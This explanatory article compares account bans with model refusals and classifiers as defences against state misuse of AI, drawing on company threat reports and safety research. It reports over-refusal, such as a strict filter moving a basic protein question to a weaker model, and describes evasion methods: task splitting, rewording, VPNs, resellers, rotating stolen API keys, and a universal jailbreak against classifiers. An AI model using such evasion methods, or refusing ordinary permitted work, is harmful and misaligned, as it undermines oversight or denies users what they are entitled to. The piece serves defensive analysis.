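# Account bans and model refusals as defences against state misuse of AI

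## State misuse of AI models and the two places a company can stop it

State misuse of AI models means governments, or people who work for them, using commercial AI systems to run covert propaganda, break into computers, or watch or harass critics. The companies that sell access to the models defend against this mainly by finding and banning the accounts behind it, and by training the models to refuse harmful requests from anyone. They support that training with filtering software, which catches some of what the training misses.

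Account bans and model refusals work from different information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, including the use of fake accounts, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, much as a student might ask it to polish a status report on a group project.

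The two requests are identical as instructions. The pasted text can help the model tell them apart, since few students report on hashtags that fake accounts have launched. But an operator can remove the revealing details or send the report one innocuous paragraph at a time, and a model that spots the problem can only refuse to improve the prose. An investigator who opens the account's history finds the refused plan and then, two weeks later, a report on its execution, among other reports on the harassment of Chinese dissidents abroad. OpenAI banned the account. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, as saying that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy". Most of this information came from the account's requests to edit text.

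### The operations and the people behind them

An influence operation is an effort to sway public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses almost this definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the term slightly more broadly in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), saying only that operators "typically" conceal themselves. That definition can include state broadcasters, whose ownership is publicly known even when their staff hide it from Anthropic.

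A cyber operation means breaking into, spying on or damaging computer systems, or preparing to do so. One user in the Anthropic report targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties this user to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The same company reports also cover surveillance. In Mali, one consultant who likely worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks.

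A state-linked operator is a person or group working for a government, or for a contractor or institution that serves one. The link is often a matter of judgement. Anthropic has high confidence that 16 of the accounts it banned belonged to units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. It has only low confidence that a China-based user who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for state security rather than part of the service itself. OpenAI wrote in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that the people behind one set of ChatGPT accounts were "likely" a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

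State media staff are easier to link to a government than firms for hire. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write screen captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. Firms for hire sell to whoever pays, which gives a government deniability. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and banned the account and the organisation, although it found no evidence that any government directed the work.

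### From sign-up to ban

The earliest check restricts access by country. OpenAI allows no access from China or Russia, and Anthropic has similar restrictions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended them to any organisation more than half owned by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic feared that such firms could come under legal pressure to help intelligence services. It also feared distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that firms from restricted countries were still getting access through subsidiaries.

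Individuals can get in even more easily. The Chinese and Russian operators in OpenAI's reports used VPNs, software that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, and Anthropic's Iranian users used both VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Users can also go through a reseller, which sells access to a company's model, often without permission and through many accounts. However, the country rule also gives the company a reason to ban users who get in. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists sign-up from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban in itself, so the company doesn't have to prove what the user was doing.

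Once a user has access to the model, it may still refuse a request. A refusal is the model's trained decision not to carry out all or part of a request. Partial refusals are common enough to matter. One of the Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to design a system to automatically collect the posts of "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but nothing on how to collect it.

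Refusals work least well against dual-use requests, which are harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. The Iranian units ran into refusals when they asked Claude outright for profiles of people or for propaganda, but Claude complied with many of their requests for surveillance software, presumably because much of that code looks like any other code. Operators can also create this ambiguity through task splitting, which means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

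Separate programs called classifiers monitor conversations in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude that are prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to make malware, for instance, the system can add instructions that steer the main model's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether.

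The same classifiers also flag accounts for the company to review, so which defence they belong to depends on how they are used. A classifier that blocks or changes an answer, regardless of who sent the request, belongs with refusals in what can be called the model-level layer. One that lets the answer through but flags the account for review is part of account enforcement, which involves detecting, investigating and banning the accounts or organisations behind misuse.

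Review happens later than refusal and covers more material. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, looking for behaviour that seems harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also lists tips from partners and public sources as leads. All of this depends on the company having kept the conversations. Under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and answers, the company has much less to review.

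If the evidence holds up, the company bans the accounts and sometimes the whole organisation. The effect of a ban depends on what the operator still needs. In Mali, the ban cut off the consultant's engineering help, but Anthropic acknowledges that it did not affect the finished platform, which ran on the customer's own machines with a local model. An operator who still needs a model may attempt a return, which means regaining access to the same company's models through new or borrowed accounts. The other option is displacement, a move to another model or method, which can follow a refusal as easily as a ban.

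### The two layers side by side

| | Model-level layer (refusals and blocking classifiers) | Account enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One request, with the conversation around it | The history of an account, or of several connected accounts |
| When it acts | Before or during the answer | Usually after many answers; at sign-up where country rules apply |
| Information it uses | The text of the request and of the answer | Weeks or months of prompts, sign-up and connection data, outside tips, traces of the operation online |
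| Cost of a mistake to an innocent user | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model | Loss of the account unless an appeal succeeds |
| What the operator must do to get round it | Reword the request, hide its purpose, split the task, or use another model | Get new accounts, disguise location and habits, or buy access from a reseller |

Each mistake at the model level does little harm, but these mistakes can affect any user. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a journalist to a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

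A wrongful ban harms the person affected much more than a wrongful refusal does. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, for all causes, of which state misuse can only be a tiny part. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of the number appealed. The true error rate is unknown because most banned users never appealed. Some of them will have been spammers with no case to make, while others may have given up.

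### Measuring spread and measuring uplift

Two measures come up repeatedly in the companies' reports, and it is easy to read one as if it were the other. The Breakout Scale rates how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, set out six categories:

- Category One stays within one community on one platform.
- Category Two either reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them.
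- Category Three spreads through several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four gets into the mainstream media.
- Category Five has a celebrity, politician or other high-profile figure repeating its message.
- Category Six triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Each rating describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. Nimmo chose to measure spread because researchers watching a live operation can track a message from one community to another but have no practical way to measure whether it changes opinions. Even a planted story that a politician repeats may persuade nobody.

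The companies rate their own cases and are not always strict. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news network, which it did not connect to any state, in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts, which sounds more like Category Two by Nimmo's definitions.

Uplift is how much more an operator achieves with the model than without it. Anthropic assesses it in terms of speed, scale and depth. The Russian espionage operator had AI agents that rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it, a clear gain in speed. In China, a religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts shrank to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. But these examples are compared with an imagined operation without AI, which nobody can observe.

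An influence operation can rate highly for spread even when AI gave it very little uplift. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI placed a Russian operation in Latin America in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what their front organisation published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for.

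An accidental experiment in OpenAI's February 2026 report provides similar evidence. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Both tweets came from the same prompt, so the difference was probably due to the audience each account already had.

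### The first disclosures

Public reporting on state misuse of AI models began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that state hackers were using them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups, two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI closed their accounts. The groups had mostly wanted help with routine tasks such as translating technical papers, finding coding errors and looking up public information. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what other tools already provided. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) noted that the companies also published principles for dealing with such users, including blocking their accounts.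 OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May, and regular reports have come out since. Anthropic published three in 2025, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated an analysis from that January. OpenAI's 2024 conclusion about hacking is now outdated, because in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, the AI itself carried out or coordinated parts of the attack.

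### Four views of what works

Some argue that account enforcement is the more effective defence, because an operator's purpose is visible in an account's history but seldom in a single request. Supporters of refusals and blocking classifiers answer that these act before the harm is done and also work on operators nobody has identified. Others argue, more pessimistically, that a state can avoid both defences by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. The user behind the Takaichi campaign described already doing some of this with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Still others favour verified access, which would reserve stronger capabilities, or fewer refusals, for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

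Much of this disagreement is about facts. If operators can usually reword a refused request and carry on, refusals do little more than delay them. A ban matters little if operators finish most of their work before anyone notices them, and even less if they return within days under new names. The value of both defences also depends on how good the operators' alternatives are. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and by late November 2025 the most popular video that OpenAI could find on one of its YouTube channels had four views. Nobody knows whether a plan from ChatGPT would have done any better.

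## The case for acting on accounts

State-linked operators often ask models to do office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places "a meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone of dual-use requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. The case for account enforcement depends on how common these requests are.

### Ordinary requests

The likely Chinese operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), hackers whose targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities asked for short, polite emails from an academic or a conference organiser, and then for changes of tone and regional vocabulary. They also made more suspicious requests, such as for code to run commands on other machines over an encrypted channel,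 though system administrators write code like that too.

The clearest example is a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, whom Anthropic banned in 2026. The manager asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes in three languages and write tender documents, and Anthropic says these requests seemed "individually mundane". The goods included German magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew, likely for Russian government and defence customers. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Anyone who reads one of those briefings will see the price enquiries differently, but a model handling a price enquiry in a separate conversation usually has no access to the briefing.

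The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made the general version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. It is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the person requesting the email has no reason to show the model. A model therefore could not refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write legitimate ones.

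They similarly argue that even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist, because true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. They cite research in which such stories had 50 times the effect of false ones on vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist can ask the model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why accounts are easier to judge than requests. An account may have made hundreds of queries, so an analyst has far more evidence. The analyst can also wait for the attack and use it as evidence of intent, for instance by matching a model's output to a disinformation campaign on social media. They also suggest that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter misuse, though deterrence seems less likely for someone whose own government assigned the work.

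However, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives only limited support to account enforcement. They want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, to sit where people use the output. They count monitoring as a possible advantage of closed models, but complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to know how well it worked. They also accept that models should refuse to produce a few kinds of content that are harmful whoever asks for them, such as child sexual abuse material.

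Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't settle which measures belong where. The phishing example is also dated. In 2024, the typical worry was a model that wrote the email while a person did everything else. By 2026, the Russian espionage operator that Anthropic banned had AI workflows that registered the domains, sent the emails and watched for victims. A model that does all of that has plenty of context. The argument from missing context is therefore strongest for propaganda and paperwork, and weaker for hacking in which the model does the work itself.

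### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference an account's history can make. Suppose that one account in a million belongs to a state-linked operator, and that 60% of operators and 30% of other users ask a model to edit a text. Among a million accounts, about 300,000 innocent users and, on average, 0.6 operators would make the request. A model that refused it would turn away about 500,000 innocent users for every operator.

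Under Bayes' rule, each new sign multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an operator by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that sign is among operators than among everyone else. The ratios below are invented.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds, operator to innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Asks the model to edit a text | 2 | 1 to 500,000 |
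| Asks the model to hide the writer's nationality | 50 | 1 to 10,000 |
| The edited text appears on a network of fake accounts | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Connects from the same address as a banned account | 20 | 2 to 1 |

At odds of 2 to 1, a third of the accounts that show all four signs still belong to innocent people. That seems enough to justify a closer look but not a ban. If an investigator reads the account and finds something 50 times more common among operators than among innocent users, such as a progress report to a government office, the odds rise to 100 to 1.

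The last two signs in the table account for most of the change in the odds. They come from outside the conversation, so even a very capable model can't use them unless the company supplies them.

The multiplication works only if the signs are independent within each group, so that among innocent users, and likewise among operators, an account that shows one sign is no more likely than any other to show the next. Real signs often share a cause. A Russian opposition activist in Moscow who writes about the war in English, for example, needs a VPN to reach ChatGPT, and banned users may have connected through the same VPN. The activist also has good reason to hide being Russian.

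Suppose that, among accounts with the first three signs, innocent users share an address with a banned account just as often as operators do. The shared address is then no evidence of an operator, so its ratio is 1 instead of 20, and the odds that the account belongs to an operator are 1 to 10 instead of 2 to 1. A company that kept multiplying by 20 would believe that two-thirds of its bans were correct when only one in eleven was.

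The example also makes account enforcement look unusually good, because a request for editing is very weak evidence of misuse. A request to plan a covert campaign against a prime minister would be very strong evidence on its own, and refusing it would inconvenience hardly anyone.

Real likelihood ratios are hard to find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible damage. The top score went to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used 30 distinct attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk ones used more. The campaign stood out because its operator had chained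 the techniques together so that Claude could carry out most of the attack. This supports looking at the whole operation rather than at single steps. But the data contain only banned accounts, so they can't show how often innocent security researchers do the same things, which we would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### From a first flag to a ban

Anthropic divides its process into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In practice the steps overlap, because a name found during attribution can lead back to more accounts.

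Detection usually begins with software that flags an account. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detections and investigations, and the other two through outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to an operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off to one in Kenya. The two tips suggest that automated flags miss some operations, but nobody can count the operations that outsiders missed too.

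Investigating a blocked request can also uncover a wider operation that the block alone would not reveal. In May 2026, a Claude classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments, at a military research institute, could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions.

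Investigators then look for connected accounts and websites. LKM Company, the French advertising agency, had made its roughly 70 fake news sites look like unrelated local newsrooms. But the domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on one hosting deployment, which led Anthropic to a single Claude account. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. More than 250 commenting accounts on X, most created in June and July 2025, amplified the network.

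In every prompt, the agency asked for the same output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. It also had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Few newspapers would publish both versions, although one might reasonably ask for either.

Some links are much stronger than others. In its phishing case, OpenAI found that at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That is hard to explain innocently unless someone had stolen the address. Anthropic found that two of three related Chinese surveillance cases shared an exit point on a commercial VPN. This is weaker evidence because one exit point can serve many customers.

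### Reading the activity

Investigators next work out what the accounts were for, often by looking well beyond the conversations. OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute, published in August 2026, began with AI-generated social media posts. Users who prompted in Russian asked ChatGPT for comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The comments promoted the institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

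ChatGPT hadn't written the institute's articles, so OpenAI had to examine the website by other means. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to named experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another referred to Germany's former government, which Germans called the traffic-light coalition, as the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the phrase was probably a machine translation. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

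This case suits the argument for acting on accounts well. No refusal could have affected the articles, because their text never passed through ChatGPT. The operation used ChatGPT for a few posts promoting a think tank, which is a normal request, but those posts were enough to lead OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

### Naming who is responsible

Attribution means working out who is behind an operation, and operators often reveal this themselves. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked within or for Iranian propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Although the users had disguised their location to get access, they repeatedly named their cities, employers and roles in their chats.

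The users would have found it hard to avoid revealing whom they worked for, because they wanted ministerial plans and operating manuals, and a plan for a ministry has to mention the ministry. Some of the documents carried official branding. Since anyone can claim to work for a propaganda office, Anthropic also checked the users' roles against public sources and, for the Bina official, against account data.

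An operator who anticipates this can leave the names out and add them later, which takes more manual work. The easiest operators to attribute are therefore those who say the most about themselves, and they may not be typical.

Investigators can be more confident about which accounts belong together than about who runs them. In a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a government contractor. OpenAI judged it very likely that the Burke Institute accounts originated in Russia, but it named no agency. It also couldn't establish how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. In another case, OpenAI found an X account posting the same images as a known Chinese operation, but called this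 "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

A company can ban an account without knowing which organisation is behind it. Anthropic banned a China-based user who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, although it couldn't attribute the account to any specific organisation. It banned the account for weapons work and for using Claude from an unsupported region. Attribution matters more for deciding whether to ban a whole organisation, and for telling other companies and governments what to look for.

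After banning an operator, Anthropic uses the operator's habits to build new detectors. The operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news network had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using software that always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. A detector can look for that pattern on any account. Anthropic built one because it expected the operator to come back, as banned operators often try to do.

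### Sharing with other companies and governments

A ban by one company does not stop the operator from using other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Investigators therefore share what they find.

The Kenyan case shows how this can work. OpenAI noticed a repeat offender on its platform and told Anthropic, which looked for similar activity and found a user producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The user told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Some claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Many others praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and these might not have attracted much attention without OpenAI's tip. The user did the same for retail brands.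 Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, although it thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, provides a more formal channel. In June 2026, its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced a voluntary agreement to share information on weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged such information, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

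The update concentrates on advanced hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It doesn't mention influence operations, so a tip like the Kenyan one may still depend on one company's investigators contacting another's. The forum has no Chinese members, but it plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

Websites and social media companies need different information from the AI companies. Anthropic published the hosting identifier that connected LKM's fake newsrooms, which others can use to find sites Anthropic missed. Governments can do things that no company can, such as warn the victims of a foreign intelligence service or prosecute a contractor who travels abroad. After its October 2026 investigation of Russian and Iranian operations, OpenAI shared information on both with the relevant authorities,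 according to Bot Mutiny.

### Catching a campaign while it is being built

Social media companies usually discover an influence operation once its posts are circulating. An AI company may see it sooner, because operators use models to plan the campaign, choose its targets and write its material. This gives investigators time to act before the material is published.

Fake social media accounts need preparation. A Turkish technology company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and made each one behave like a real person for a while before using it for manipulation. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, while the project was still a pilot. The user had already created more than 255 fake social media identities, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone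 had yet used the later stages of the system on real targets.

Hacking leaves investigators much less time. In the same Anthropic report, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days would be too late to stop that intrusion, though it could prevent the next one.

Anthropic says that it disrupted LKM's network early, before the network could build a real audience, but "early" may be a generous description. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most got little visible engagement and might never have got more, so it is hard to tell whether the disruption kept the network from finding an audience or whether it would have failed anyway.

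The advantage shrinks further when an operator already has an audience, as Russian state broadcasters do, or when most of the campaign takes place elsewhere. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI mostly saw internal reports, rather than campaign content, from the Russian operation in Latin America that reached Category Five. Exceptions included the fake leaked documents that Antoniuk describes. Reports to superiors often describe what has already happened, so they can expose a campaign without giving anyone a chance to stop it.

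### Privacy

Model-level classifiers process every message, but a company can run them without storing the conversation or showing it to a person. Account enforcement needs a stored record of an account's conversations and information about connections between users, and in difficult cases an investigator has to read some of that record.

A company that keeps conversations to catch Iranian security officials also keeps the conversations of Iranians who oppose them, and others can ask for those records. In national security cases, the US government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request the content of users' conversations from Anthropic. For 2024, the company reported between 0 and 99 national security requests of all kinds, affecting between 0 and 99 accounts. The number is small, but Anthropic publishes it only as a range and after a year's delay, so outsiders would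 be slow to notice a change.

Supporters of account enforcement can reply that a company without records could barely detect patient operators. They can also point to zero data retention for customers with sensitive work, but operators can use that too. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application used a zero-retention service to hide its content from Anthropic. Companies could instead shorten retention, restrict who may open a conversation and require a strong flag before anyone does. Each of these protects innocent users but causes the company to miss some operators, and it is hard to estimate how many without real likelihood ratios.

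### Wrongful bans and scarce investigators

Careful investigations account for very few bans. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the following six months. People can't have read millions of account histories, so automated systems must have made most of these decisions. Anthropic's totals don't separate investigated bans from automated ones, so the error rate of its investigated cases is unknown.

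Bans that follow an investigation can also catch people who did nothing harmful. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a freelance Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. It judged that the team was not a state entity, although the members claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence. Eight of the nine accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work, but Anthropic's policy in these cases was to ban every account it could link to the actor. This seems reasonable for a weapons team, which could otherwise move the work to one of the other eight accounts. But flatmates, colleagues and customers of the same reseller can have accounts with similar links even if they don't share a project.

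Appeals help with some of these mistakes. Users must log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, and those banned under the usage policy can still export their data. An appeal helps the activist in Moscow much less, because the country rule alone justifies the ban even if the suspicion behind it was wrong.

The shortage of investigators makes this worse. Guru and colleagues had enough detail to map the techniques of 832 accounts over a year, and those were only some of the cyber accounts Anthropic investigated and banned. If the odds that a flagged account belongs to an operator are 1 to 10, an investigator has to read ten innocent users' histories for every operator's, which takes time and invades the privacy of all ten. Raising the threshold for flagging accounts spares most of the innocent users but lets more operators through.

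Automation can help the available staff cover more accounts. Guru and colleagues, for example, had Claude grade each user's technical skill from their prompts, and a similar system could rank accounts for human review. It would still depend on software detecting the right signs. In one of the three linked Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic found that Claude had complied with the operator's requests across many sessions without intervention.

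## The case for refusals and filters in the model

A provider has to suspect an account before banning it, but refusals and blocking classifiers apply to every account from its first request. They apply even if nobody suspects the user or the user is on someone else's account.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. For a month, the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist rotated between keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. An investigator checking one of these accounts would have found a real customer with a mostly innocent history. A ban would have cut off that customer and left the hacktivist with the other keys, whereas a filter treats a request the same way whichever key is used. Claude did help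 with this campaign. Anthropic doesn't link the hacktivist to a state, but state hackers can steal keys too.

Refusals also take effect immediately. A blocked request would have delayed even the criminals who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Opening a new account also does little to get around a filter. When Anthropic banned the platform that gave virologists hidden access to Claude, the operator returned within days but still sent sensitive biology requests to other companies' models because Claude would have rejected them.

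All of this depends on the model or the filter recognising a harmful request, which companies have to train it to do.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is to train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Human raters then compare the model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. The outcome depends on what the raters consider a good refusal. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment at OpenAI in which some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Vague instructions to raters can also make the model refuse too often.

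Mu and colleagues replaced much of this human judgement with written rules. They divided a sample policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A second model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a given answer. Training then rewards the total

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where H is a score for helpfulness, each φ comes from those probabilities, and each w is a weight that the researchers fit to sample answers with a known ranking. A refusal that lectures the user therefore earns less than one that apologises briefly.

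This method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human ratings. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, which suggests that training on human ratings lost more through needless refusals than it gained in safety. The rules need a capable grader, though. The largest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

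These methods use the policy only to mark the model's answers, so the model has to infer the rules from its marks. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the model learns the text of the policy. OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant rules, and records its reasoning and answer. It then trains the model on the request, reasoning and answer without the rules, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being given them. Further training rewards answers that are rated highly by a second model, which is given the policy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguises a request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model works out what the user wants, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

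### From flat refusals to partial answers

Even a model that reasons about the rules can give too much weight to how a request sounds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same information about igniting a firework material in two ways. The model fully answered the question that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded a little more like a plan.

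For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the focus of training from the user's intent to the content of the answer. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is the product of the two. In an invented example, a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. If a user openly states an intent to harm someone, the policy still calls for a refusal.

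Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained with the new method and the other trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the second's. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. But in automated tests, the first model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, a category that includes hacking. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

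Some evidence suggests that the failures become milder. Among unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this difference can't all be attributed to the new training. Later research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds explanations and safer alternatives.

A partial answer can still help an operator, as ChatGPT's advice on data management probably helped the one who wanted to monitor "key persons".

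### Filters around the model

A company can replace a classifier without retraining the main model. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on users' requests and another on the model's answers. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7% to computing costs. Outsiders whom Anthropic paid to try to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. Researchers have published successful attacks on both trained refusals and early classifiers.

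An answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that reads both together and keeps checking as the model writes. This made the system harder to break but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they added a cheaper first stage that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. The first stage never refuses anything itself, so fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable.

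Their cheapest first stage is a linear probe, which uses the internal activity of the model that is writing the answer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model produces thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

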